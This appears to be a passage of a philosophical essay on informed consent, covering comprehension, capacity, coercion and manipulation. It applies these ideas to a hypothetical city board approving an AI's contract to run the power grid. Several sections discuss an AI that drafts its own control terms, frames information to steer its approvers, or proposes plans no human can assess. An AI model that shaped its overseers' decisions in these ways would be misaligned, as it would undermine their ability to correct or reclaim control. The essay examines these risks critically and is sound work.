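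*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes typical consent forms as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level, roughly what American schools expect of a sixteen-year-old. By a common estimate, about half of American adults read at an 8th-grade level or below. Putting the same form on a screen can help a little. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* covers 20 studies that compared electronic consent with paper, and in each one, either people understood the electronic version better or there was no significant difference.

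### Does valid consent require comprehension?

If people must understand everything that researchers have to disclose, a great many participants in these studies did not validly consent. Faden and Beauchamp's account tends to support this conclusion, since it requires substantial understanding for an autonomous authorisation. Several philosophers think the conclusion shows that the requirement is flawed.

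In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) criticizes the standard view that valid consent requires comprehension. He argues that it turns an ethical ideal into a minimum standard, makes researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand, and would end many studies that are otherwise ethical. The last objection would not persuade someone who thinks those studies wrong their participants, so the case against requiring comprehension needs an account of what disclosure is for, if not to produce understanding.

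Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, imagine a drug with several risks. One researcher knows of risks A and B and discloses both. Another knows of A, B and C but discloses only A and B. Both warn that there may be unknown risks. Their two participants understand the same things, yet only the first seems to have given valid consent. Bromwich and Millum conclude that the difference lies in the researchers' conduct. By withholding risk C, the second researcher took control of a decision that belonged to the participant. They call this fraudulent disclosure, even when the motive is kind.

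On Bromwich and Millum's account, a researcher must give the person a fair opportunity to understand. She must be willing and able to explain the relevant facts, without a flood of jargon, in a way she reasonably thinks the person can follow, and she must make that willingness clear. Bromwich and Millum still think that a person must understand something about what she is agreeing to, but not necessarily everything the researcher has to disclose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer use fairness to argue for a similar position, that consent is valid if the researcher has treated the person fairly, even when comprehension remains poor. One attraction of this position is that researchers can know whether they have explained something properly, even though they can never be sure what another person has understood.

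The two sides are closer than they first appear, because nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a person must understand a basic description of the act they consent to. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, separates this from understanding the act's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Sreenivasan, for instance, would have a participant understand what it means to consent and roughly what will happen, such as injections. Dougherty has doubts about requiring even this much, because people seem able to consent to a surprise. The serious disagreement is about whether a person must also understand the risks and alternatives.

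### Cancer cells in Brooklyn

In 1963 three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly a weakened body would reject foreign cells. The physician who obtained most of the consents told patients that the injection was a skin test for immunity or resistance, and that a lump would form and disappear within a few weeks. He did not mention cancer or say that this was an experiment. The researchers believed the cells would do no harm, and worried about "the phobia and ignorance that surrounds the word cancer".

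This was wrong under both theories. For Faden and Beauchamp, the patients authorised a skin test without knowing that they were taking part in cancer research. For Bromwich and Millum, the researchers' fear of the word "cancer" shows that they expected it to affect patients' decisions, and they therefore had to use it.

The theories would lead to different verdicts if the researchers had been honestly mistaken, say because a supplier had sent them cancer cells in a mislabelled vial. The patients would have been just as ignorant, but nobody would have been controlling what they knew. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, discusses an example of Dougherty's with the same structure. Courtney refuses to store anything that once belonged to a dictator. Candace asks her to look after some antique skis, which used to be Stalin's. In one version Candace knows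 this and doesn't tell her, and in the other neither of them knows. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both versions, so if consent depends only on that, it fails in both or in neither.

It seems more natural to me to say that Candace wrongs Courtney only in the first version, but that in both versions Courtney has not decided to store Stalin's skis.

That difference matters for AI-shaped decisions, because an approver can be badly mistaken about a proposal without anyone having deceived them.

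### The patient who ignores a clear explanation

Bromwich and Millum imagine Dawn, who has asthma and sees an advertisement for a study that offers a free check-up and up to $260. Dr Abrams sends her a readable consent form. She gets bored within two minutes and goes back to watching television. When she meets Dr Abrams, she is too embarrassed to admit this, so she says it all seems straightforward and signs.

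On Faden and Beauchamp's account, Dawn has probably not authorised the study's risks, since she does not know what they are. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be valid, because Abrams gave her a fair chance to learn the risks and she is responsible if she has made a poor decision. They seem right that Abrams has not wronged her. If she later suffered a side effect that the form described, she could hardly complain that he had kept it from her.

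But suppose Abrams discovers before the first dose that Dawn has read nothing. Most people would expect him to explain the risks again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this kind of case against theories that treat consent only as a protection against abuse, because the doctor has a reason to try again even though there has been no abuse. Defenders of those theories can reply that the duty to try again has another source, such as concern for her welfare. Even so, giving Dawn a fair opportunity to learn the risks shows that Abrams behaved well, but it is not evidence that she weighed the risks and accepted them.

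Gabriel, another of Bromwich and Millum's characters, has joined half a dozen trials at the same hospital. He tells Dr Chang that he stopped reading after a couple of paragraphs, that he trusts her judgment more than his own, and that he will join if she thinks the study is okay. He may know no more about this study than Dawn does about hers, but his consent looks sounder because he understands what trials generally involve, has told Chang how little he has read, and has chosen to rely on her.

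Some philosophers take a middle view, that a person can validly consent with poor comprehension if she knows it is poor and either withholds judgment on what she does not understand or prefers to go ahead anyway. They might say the same of experiences that nobody can grasp beforehand. Someone who knows that she does not know the risks can ask about them, wait, or find an adviser, while someone who wrongly believes there are none has no reason to do so. The person must know which facts she is missing, not just that she sometimes makes mistakes.

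This is a sensible position, but it would validate fewer real consents than one might hope. In a study of 105 Argentine rheumatology patients that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 51.4 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 percent scored high on a test. The two scales may not match exactly, but at least a third of the patients apparently thought they knew more than they did. People with the therapeutic misconception have the same problem, since they hold a false belief and are not aware of a gap in their knowledge.

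### When an AI does the explaining

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose that large language models should conduct part of the consent conversation. A doctor would first discuss the patient's goals and introduce the system. The patient would then talk to a clinically validated model at home, for as long as she liked. The model would write a report listing her questions, her concerns and anything she seemed not to understand. The doctor would read the report, go over the gaps with her, and confirm her consent.

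Patients often keep quiet because they do not want to waste the doctor's time. In a Canadian study, 10 percent of trial participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. A patient could ask a model the same question repeatedly, at any hour and in her own language. Allen and colleagues predict that some patients might be more open with a model than with a doctor, and that more might refuse treatment if they could do so without embarrassment. Studies of electronic consent are encouraging, but a form on a screen is very different from a conversation that adapts to the patient.

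The proposal also has risks, many of which Allen and colleagues discuss. Patients might click through the conversation as they do terms and conditions, or trust the model's statements too much because they come from a computer. A text-based model may miss signs of distress. A model that helps a patient work out her values could steer her by the order of its questions, for example by implying how much quality of life she should give up to live longer. Commercial interests could also influence the model, as they influence doctors.

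A more basic difficulty is that whoever improves the patient's comprehension also selects what she learns about. If a model spends forty minutes on back surgery and two on physiotherapy, she may end up understanding surgery better than most patients do. She would do well on a quiz about surgery, but her score would not show that she had barely considered physiotherapy. If the same model wrote both the quiz and the report, the doctor might not notice this either, because a gap the model had missed would not appear in the report.

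Comparing the choices of patients who used the model with those of patients who did not would not be conclusive because, as Allen and colleagues point out, the choices should differ if the model is helping people understand. They suggest checking whether patients can explain their choices in terms of their own values and whether they stick to those choices. They also recommend independent audits of how the model orders and frames the options, and note that auditors can study a model's conversations more systematically than a doctor's. That is an advantage, but the auditors would need their own list of what the model should have covered. It would also help if someone independent wrote the questions that test the patient's understanding.

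Bromwich and Millum argue that a researcher who learns how people typically misunderstand trials gains power over their decisions, and must change her explanations accordingly. An AI that has talked to thousands of patients could predict many of their misunderstandings. If its operator knew that a certain phrase left most people wrongly thinking an operation was reversible, and kept the phrase, the patients would not have had a fair opportunity to understand.

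### What the energy board must grasp

The members of the energy board cannot understand everything about running a power grid, and they do not need to. Few of them could follow how the AI forecasts demand or balances supply, but they probably could not follow how the city's engineers do it now either.

The members need to understand what they would be handing over. They should know who could override the AI and how quickly, how the city could end the contract and at what cost, and whether anyone could still run the grid by hand after ten years. They should also have a realistic idea of the worst failures, and know that the AI drafted the terms under which it would take control.

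The line belongs here because these facts determine whether the board could recover from its other mistakes. If the members trust a forecast that turns out to be wrong, they can use the override or leave the contract, but if they have misunderstood the override and the exit terms, they may be unable to recover. An engineer can vouch for the forecast, but she cannot decide for them how much control the city should give up.

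A member who thinks the city is buying software to advise its engineers has made a mistake like the therapeutic misconception, and has not approved this contract in any useful sense. A member who expects power failures to fall by a third, when a quarter is more likely, has made a misestimation. That error might matter a great deal if it decided the vote, but she still knows what kind of arrangement she is voting for.

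Clear papers and plenty of time would not excuse board members who never read the exit terms. Dawn's neglect mostly affected Dawn, while a board's carelessness affects residents who never had a chance to read the contract. Giving the board a fair opportunity to read the terms might show that the supplier dealt honestly, but the residents need the board to have actually read them.

Members can take technical matters on trust if they know that they are doing so and whom they are trusting. A member who says "I can't judge the forecast, but our chief engineer has tested it" knows the limits of her own knowledge. A member may be unaware of those limits if the AI explained the forecast so well that she feels she understands it.

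The board could use a form of teach-back before it votes. The city's own lawyers and engineers would write a few open questions, such as who would control the grid on the first day and how the city would take it back. Each member would answer in her own words, without the AI's summary, and the lawyers would compare the answers with the contract. If the board were about to approve the contract by five votes to four, and one of the five believed the city could cancel at a month's notice when the contract requires two years' notice, the lawyers would learn before the vote that the majority depended on a mistake.

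## Capacity: whether a person is able to decide

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and someone who has it can still decide carelessly. If the city's lawyers quizzed the energy board before its vote, they would find out what each member understood, but not whether a member who gave a wrong answer could have given the right one. She might have skimmed the contract, or she might have early dementia.

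### The four abilities

Clinicians usually look for four abilities. Suppose a surgeon advises a woman with gangrene to let him amputate her foot. She must be able to understand what he tells her, for example that gangrene can spread and kill. She must also be able to appreciate that this applies to her. If she agrees that gangrene kills but insists that her own black toes are only dirty, she does not appreciate her situation. She must be able to reason about the choice by comparing life without the foot with the risk of keeping it, based on what she cares about. She must also be able to express a choice and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it.

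To assess these abilities, a clinician explains the condition and the options, and asks the patient to describe them in her own words. He then asks whether she believes she has the condition, how she compares the options and what she has decided. Some clinicians use standard interviews that score each ability, but they still have to judge how much ability is enough. A frightened or exhausted patient may do worse than she otherwise would, so if she does poorly in the evening, the clinician may have reason to repeat the interview the next morning.

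### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a similar test for England and Wales. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision by any means. Lawyers call this a functional test because it concerns what she can do. Northern Ireland's equivalent adds "appreciate" to the list, but the UK Supreme Court treated the two tests as materially the same in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

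The test is not especially demanding. A person need only follow an explanation in simple language or pictures, and she may pass even if she soon forgets it. But the information she must understand includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding.

The opening part of the Act, *Persons who lack capacity*, makes it harder for others to take a decision away from someone. They must assume she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed, and they may not do so merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if her inability to decide results from a temporary or permanent impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain.

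The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* say that this definition concerns a person's ability to decide a particular matter at a particular time, not a general ability to make decisions. A person whose condition fluctuates may be able to make a decision on Tuesday that she could not make on Monday. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, gives moving into a care home as an example of a complicated decision that someone may be unable to make even if she can make simpler ones.

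*A Local Authority v JB* (2021) concerned a man who wanted sexual relations with women. The first judge had asked only whether he had the capacity to consent to sex. The UK Supreme Court thought the question was whether he could decide to engage in it, which required him to be able to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact consent. His lawyer objected that the Act exists to protect the person with the impairment, not the public. The court answered that the foreseeable consequences of a decision include consequences for other people. By the same reasoning, the energy board must be able to understand the consequences of its decision for the residents' power supply.

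The court also limited what an assessor may demand. JB did not have to foresee more consequences, or analyse them more finely, than people with full capacity normally do. Otherwise, the law would require more thought from a disabled person than from anyone else. *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a barristers' summary from 39 Essex Chambers, describes the underlying question as whether the information is something anyone should be able to understand.

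### Riskier choices and the sliding scale

Many bioethicists think a person needs more decision-making ability to make a riskier choice. On this sliding scale, a mildly confused man might be able to accept an antibiotic for pneumonia but not to refuse it. An assessor can mistakenly take a decision away from someone able to make it, or leave it to someone who is not. The second mistake becomes more serious as the likely harm grows, so defenders of the scale think it reasonable to require more ability.

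The objection is that the scale lets assessors overrule choices they dislike. The man has to understand the same facts about the antibiotic and compare the same two outcomes whether he accepts it or refuses it. If he can make that comparison, it is odd to say he loses the ability when he reaches the answer his doctor thinks dangerous. In practice, a patient who agrees with the doctor may face few questions, while one who disagrees has to prove she is able to decide. This comes close to treating an unwise decision as proof of incapacity, which the Act forbids.

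Under a better version of the scale, assessors would check more carefully when the stakes are high, but wouldn't require more ability. A high-stakes decision may also involve more consequences to understand, whichever option the person chooses. The Act's code of practice, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in JB's case, describes understanding as "even more important" when a decision could have serious or grave consequences. That wording is consistent with either version of the scale, but the court's limit on what assessors may demand supports the version that doesn't require more ability.

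The sliding scale could do particular harm when an AI has shaped the decision. If the AI's supplier persuaded the city that rejecting the contract was the risky choice, people might question the competence only of members who opposed it. The lawyers should ask every member the same questions, however she intends to vote.

### Having an ability and using it

Almost any member of a city board would pass these tests, including one who approved the contract without opening it. Faden and Beauchamp would say she had not authorised it, because she did not understand it. Laypeople seem more willing to say that she had.

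In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2022), Demaree-Cotton and Sommers gave people stories about someone who says yes to a request. In one version the character can weigh the pros and cons and does so. In another he has the ability but doesn't use it, and in the third he lacks it. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that he had consented.

| Story | Able, and used the ability | Able, but did not use it | Unable |
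|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with a specific failure such as acting on impulse (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two experiments, careless consent counted about as much as careful consent. In the second, Marvin has elective ankle surgery because of an impulse, peer pressure, a superstition or a failure to get information. Participants learned that he would have refused if he had thought about it properly, and they still mostly agreed that he had consented.

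The results differed in the third experiment, in which Jessica, in hospital after a procedure, lets Sam sell a bracelet that is precious to her. When she was clear-headed, ratings of her consent fell by about a point if she gave the sale no thought. Some participants apparently doubted that a woman recovering in hospital was as capable as the story claimed, so they may have taken her carelessness as a sign of incapacity. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers also excluded about half the people they recruited for this experiment, mostly for failing comprehension questions.

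The researchers conclude that ordinary people generally think consent requires the ability to decide autonomously, but not the use of that ability. The comparisons between versions fit this conclusion. However, in the first two experiments, the average rating for a character who lacked the ability was still above the midpoint. Many participants may have given a spoken yes a lot of weight.

The bracelet story also shows that people can treat consent as valid and still condemn whoever relied on it. When Jessica was able to decide but didn't think, 57 percent said the bracelet now belonged to the innocent buyer, compared with 21 percent when medication had left her unable to decide. Participants mostly thought Sam had acted wrongly in both versions. The public might similarly regard a board's unthinking vote as binding but blame the supplier who took advantage of it.

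### Deciding for someone who cannot

Before anyone decides for a person, they should try to help her decide for herself, which is called supported decision-making. Official commentary on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggests finding a place where she is comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help her express her views. The decision remains hers as long as the helper does not make it for her.

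If a patient cannot decide even with help, doctors may turn to instructions she gave earlier or to a proxy. The proxy either tries to make the decision she would have made (substituted judgement) or chooses what is best for her (best interests). England's Mental Capacity Act uses best interests, but whoever decides must consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so the two standards often lead to the same answer. They can conflict when she would have chosen something bad for her, such as refusing a safe treatment on religious grounds.

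Relatives may not know what she would have wanted, or may confuse it with what they want themselves. Some bioethicists have therefore proposed software that would predict her choice. One kind would use surveys of what similar people want, and another would learn from her messages, records and past decisions. Either might predict her choice more accurately than a distressed relative, but she would not have consented.

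*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) discusses two objections to the idea that it matters what someone would have agreed to. One is that hypothetical consent can no more replace actual consent than hypothetical water can quench thirst. The other is that hypothetical consent gives no reason of its own. If an unconscious patient would accept a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already gives the doctor a reason to proceed.

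Enoch replies to the second objection that the patient might have accepted out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family, or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed in all three cases, the permission seems to depend on what they share, which is that she would have said yes.

Enoch's answer to the first objection depends on why consent matters in a given case. He imagines two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against it, and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the patient who fears needles, but he is unsure about the Christian Scientist. Her refusal would express who she is, while the other patient may see his fear as an obstacle he wants to be rid of.

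Enoch calls the value at stake here non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value, but consent also protects sovereignty, which means having the final say. For example, Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions.

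This creates a problem for prediction software. A program that accurately predicted choices would predict that the patient with the needle phobia would refuse treatment, but on Enoch's account the doctor may treat him anyway. The program would have to distinguish the patient's commitments from his fears, and his past choices may not show the difference. Even a program that could do this could not exercise a capable person's right to make the final decision. Enoch thinks both values matter in politics too, so the energy board would still have to vote even if a program could reliably predict that it would approve the contract.

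### A plan that no approver can assess

The board's members can understand who would control the grid and how the city could take it back. But suppose a far more capable AI proposed to redesign the city's whole energy system, and neither the members nor any engineer could work out whether the plan was good. The members are healthy adults, but it is unclear whether they would be able to approve it.

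People asked to approve an AI's plan they cannot follow may be unable to make that decision, even if they can make others, because capacity depends on the decision. If they cannot weigh the plan's consequences even with every practicable help, they fail the functional test. The Mental Capacity Act would still not class them as lacking capacity, because it also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. But that requirement limits when other people may take over someone's decisions, and meeting the Act's standard does not make a healthy person better able to weigh the plan.

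If this answer is right, the board's approval would not authorise the plan. In medicine, someone else usually decides for a patient who lacks capacity. That would be disastrous here, because the only party able to decide for the members would be the AI that wrote the plan. The members would have to reject the plan or ask for something smaller that they could judge and reverse, such as a one-year trial in a single district.

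The other answer starts from the presumption of capacity, so a test that every healthy adult would fail seems to be the wrong one. Patients consent to brain surgery without being able to assess the surgeon's technique, and nobody thinks they lack capacity because the surgeon knows more. The law accepts a simple explanation of what will happen and requires no more analysis than capable adults ordinarily do.

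On this view, the members could authorise the redesign if they understood its broad nature and main consequences, and they would keep the right to refuse it. But their approval would be very weak evidence that the plan was good, so the city would need other evidence, such as trials and independent checks. No human could check whether a simplified explanation of the plan left out something important, in the way that other surgeons can check a surgeon's explanation to a patient.

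The second answer is more convincing if someone can state the main consequences accurately in ordinary terms. A member can understand "power cuts every evening for the first winter" without following the calculations behind it. The answer fails if people have no concepts for the important consequences. Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans who serve the interests of ants. In one story, the humans may take only actions that the ants could recognise. They may lead an infected ant away from its colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies die. Refusing every plan that the approvers cannot understand might lead to similar losses.

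In another story, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood space travel and relativity. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because ants that understood these things would no longer be the same kind of creature. Enoch's doctor, by contrast, only has to imagine her patient awake. The more the imagined approver differs from the real one, the less we can learn about the real one's commitments from hypothetical consent.

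AI may never move beyond what people could learn with enough time and help, in which case they could still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer finds this somewhat plausible, given how far language and culture have taken human understanding, but sees no grounds for confidence. The board would also have trouble telling whether this was the case, because the AI's simple explanation might leave out the consequences it could not put into words.

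A compromise would be to ask the members only whether they were happy with how the new system was working. English law used to hold that people who lacked capacity to decide on their care could not consent to confinement, for example in a care home they were not free to leave. In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled that such a person can validly consent if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) quotes the court's condition that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

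The ruling concerns the right to liberty and does not lower the standard for consent to treatment. Three charities called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, argues that the ruling may have permitted a violation of the Magna Carta guarantee against unlawful detention. If a contented resident's confinement no longer counts as a deprivation of liberty, she loses the right to have a court review it as one, and she may be unable to see why she would need a review.

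City residents could be content with an AI-run energy system for years without knowing how it was affecting their chances of ever running it themselves. Their contentment would be some reason to leave the system in place, but it could not count as prior consent to the plan.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient's refusal of an intervention in her body often counts even when she lacks the capacity or information to give valid consent. A board's decisions don't concern its own body, but it could adopt the same rule for plans it cannot assess. Its refusal would then always stop a plan, even though its approval would not be enough for the plan to go ahead.

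## Voluntariness: coercion, inducement, manipulation and persuasion

Board members can stop a plan only if they are free to refuse it. They might understand every detail of a contract and still approve it because they feared what the supplier would do otherwise, or because a cleverly written draft had steered them. People influence one another constantly, usually harmlessly, so the hard part of judging voluntariness is deciding which influences control a decision.

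### Threats

One person coerces another by threatening to make her seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this definition, which it associates with Alan Wertheimer and which most philosophers accept in some form.

The words "or than she should be" mean that telling a threat from an offer requires knowing what the person was already owed. If a surgeon tells a patient that he will give her pain relief only if she joins his trial, he is making a threat, even if he has not yet given her any, because she is entitled to it. If he tells her that she can have an experimental drug only by joining the trial, he is making an offer, because she has no claim to the drug and refusing leaves her where she was.

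Medical ethics is stricter than this definition. A doctor's threat of slight pain would invalidate a patient's consent, although slight pain leaves nobody seriously worse off. Unspoken threats can count too. A patient whose own doctor invites him to join her study may fear that she will take less care of him if he declines. If his fear is well founded, the usual view is that his consent is invalid. Many people consider it invalid even when the doctor has done nothing to cause the fear, because a patient who depends on her cannot easily rule out worse care.

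The energy board could be in a similar position if the city already relied on the supplier for daily forecasts of demand. Members might worry about losing the forecasts if they voted no, even if nobody had suggested it. Before the vote, the city could have the supplier promise in writing to continue the forecasts whatever the result.

### Consent in a locked hospital

Louis Smith had spent more than 17 years in Michigan's Ionia State Hospital when he agreed to experimental brain surgery. A county court had committed him in 1955 as a "criminal sexual psychopath", without trying him on the charge that he had murdered and then raped a student nurse. In 1972 two doctors at a state clinic in Detroit wanted to compare a hormone-suppressing drug with surgery on the amygdala, deep in the brain, as treatments for uncontrollable aggression. They had planned on 24 subjects, but Smith was the only suitable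 candidate they found for the surgery.

On paper, his consent was unusually thorough. He signed a form that listed paralysis, difficulty thinking and death among the risks, and his parents signed it too. One committee approved the science, and another, made up of a law professor, a monsignor and an accountant, approved the consent. Then a man named Kaimowitz told the *Detroit Free Press* about the plan and sued. The state withdrew the money and the doctors gave up the project, but the judges decided to settle the legal question anyway.

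In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court held that patients detained against their will cannot validly consent to experimental psychosurgery. The judges doubted the patients' capacity to consent because staff had made nearly every decision for them for years. They also doubted that the patients could be adequately informed, because little was known about the surgery's effects. Finally, they doubted that consent could be voluntary, because the hospital controlled everything that mattered to Smith, a patient who had agreed to the surgery, including whether he could have a lamp in his room or picnic with his family on the grounds. His release might also depend on his cooperation. Smith testified that he had agreed partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative.

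Nobody had threatened Smith. Andrew Watson, a doctor who testified, preferred to speak of pressure rather than coercion, because "coercion" implies that someone is doing it deliberately. But the case may still fit Wertheimer's definition of coercion. The same court had ruled in March 1973 that Smith's detention was unconstitutional, so he should already have been free. If he could get out sooner by having surgery, the hospital was attaching a condition to a release it already owed him.

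Smith's later decision supports the judges. In January 1973, while he was waiting for the operation, a member of the consent committee asked whether he would want it if he were not confined. He said yes, if tests showed that it would help. After the court freed him, he withdrew his consent. The trial had also brought out a great deal of evidence against the surgery, so freedom may not have been the only reason he changed his mind. Still, the committee's question was sensible, and the answer he gave in confinement did not predict his choice once he was free.

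The defendants replied that 13 other Ionia patients had written to say they did not want the surgery, which suggested that detained patients could refuse. The Wayne County Circuit Court called the letter irrelevant and noted that nobody had shown any attempt to obtain those patients' consent. The court seems to have dismissed the letter too quickly, since it is some evidence that patients could resist the pressure. But the ruling was narrow. The court said that detained patients could consent to established brain operations, so their dependence on the hospital did not invalidate every consent they gave, but it did when the procedure was also dangerous, irreversible and unlikely to help them.

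A city's first vote on an AI's contract is likely to be freer than its later vote on renewal. If the city rejects the contract today, it still has its own engineers. When the contract comes up for renewal in ten years, the city may have nobody else who can run the grid, and the members may approve the renewal because they cannot risk annoying the supplier.

### Offers that are hard to refuse

An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it prevents a person from thinking properly about the risks. Suppose a trial with a small risk of liver failure pays $20,000. One volunteer weighs the money against the risk and decides to join. Another joins thinking only about the money, and takes in nothing the researcher says about the risk. Only the second volunteer's consent is in doubt, though both received the same offer, so a payment is not undue merely because it is generous. Ethics committees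 worry a good deal about undue inducement, but philosophers who have examined the idea worry less because they think offers rarely affect people's reasoning in this way.

Someone may also accept an offer because every alternative is terrible, but this alone does not make their consent involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get an expensive life-saving drug only by joining a risky or very unpleasant study, which provides it free. Some people think his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. The same reasoning would apply to a rich woman with a fatal disease who can buy the only drug that will save her, but whose side effects are awful. Her consent would be involuntary too, so her doctor could not give her the drug, which is absurd.

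It does not seem enough to reply that the poor man's predicament results from injustice and the rich woman's from nature. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated the limbs of people who would otherwise have died. Some may have been trapped because builders had ignored safety rules, or because of what the United States itself had done to Haitian politics. The doctors were still right to operate on those who agreed.

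Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest that a lack of options makes consent involuntary only if the offer unfairly removed them. A robber who demands someone's money or their life takes away the option of keeping both. The researchers leave the poor man with every option he had before and add one. This explains the examples well, but the poor man's case remains troubling. If the researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined, his decision about the study would seem freer and their invitation easier to defend. His consent may be valid, but the researchers may still be taking advantage of him if they could easily have offered the drug without conditions.

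It would matter why the energy board had only one contract to consider. If no other company had bid, the members would lack alternatives but could still consent. If the supplier had made the city's data unreadable to its competitors, the supplier itself would have removed the alternatives.

### From persuasion to control

Faden and Beauchamp, with Nancy King, placed influences on a range in 1986, from those that do not control a person at all to those that control her completely. Persuasion is at the noncontrolling end, as when a doctor gives a patient good reasons to take a drug and she accepts them. Coercion is at the other end.

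Many cases fall in between. In one example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug. She is not convinced that she needs it, but he intimidates her, and she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. They call this manipulation. Since they require only that a decision be substantially free from control, a severe case would invalidate consent but a mild one would not.

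Their range works best for pressure that the person can feel, as when the patient sees her doctor frowning at her. Someone who does not notice an influence has no reason to resist it, so she will not find it hard to resist, yet it may determine what she does.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts and finds difficulties with all of them.

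Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers much of what people fear from software, but not a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. They know exactly what he is doing and why, and he may still wear them down. Guilt trips and peer pressure are usually just as obvious.

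A second account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do that if it worked as well as people imagine. But in *Othello*, Iago's manipulation relies on Othello's reasoning. He leaves a handkerchief where Othello will conclude from it that his wife may be unfaithful. Loosening the account to cover any non-rational influence would make a graphic picture of what smoking does to people count as manipulation, even if it helped a smoker take seriously a danger she already knew about.

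Michael Klenk's account of manipulation focuses on the influencer's attitude. On this view, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals to the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This describes the nagging teenager and Iago, but it also describes harmless people. A man may wear a good suit to a job interview only because interviewers like suits, without caring whether a suit is a reason to hire anyone. Klenk could call this trivial manipulation, but then calling something manipulation would not show that it had invalidated anyone's consent.

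Some other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which covers Iago's deception of Othello but not nagging. Others define it as pressure, which has the opposite problem. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential and argues that it also fails. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but does not explain what the two have in common.

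Anne Barnhill has suggested that applied ethics can often do without a definition of manipulation. One can instead ask which feature of an influence led someone to call it manipulative, and whether that feature is a problem. This is a sensible way to examine an approval. If a board member complains that the AI's draft manipulated her, the city's lawyers can find out whether the draft hid something, frightened her or wore her down, and whether she would have voted the same way without it.

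### Framing and nudging in the clinic

In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues published *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, which became the standard demonstration that wording affects medical choices. They asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some of them read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage:

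| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment itself | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Radiation was the choice of 18 percent of those who read about survivors and 44 percent of those who read about deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients. The choices were hypothetical and the survival figures are long out of date, but nobody in the experiment was told anything false or denied any relevant number.

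A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation could therefore tell her only that 90 percent of patients survive it. This would be a nudge, which Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler define as a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to get people to make better choices. Defenders of nudging point out that a surgeon has to describe the risk somehow. Even a surgeon who gives both the survival and death rates has to say one first.

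A surgeon cannot avoid framing a risk when she describes it, but she can avoid choosing the frame that will get her the answer she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man on his way to a job interview cannot avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. He is not excused for that bump just because some bumping was inevitable.

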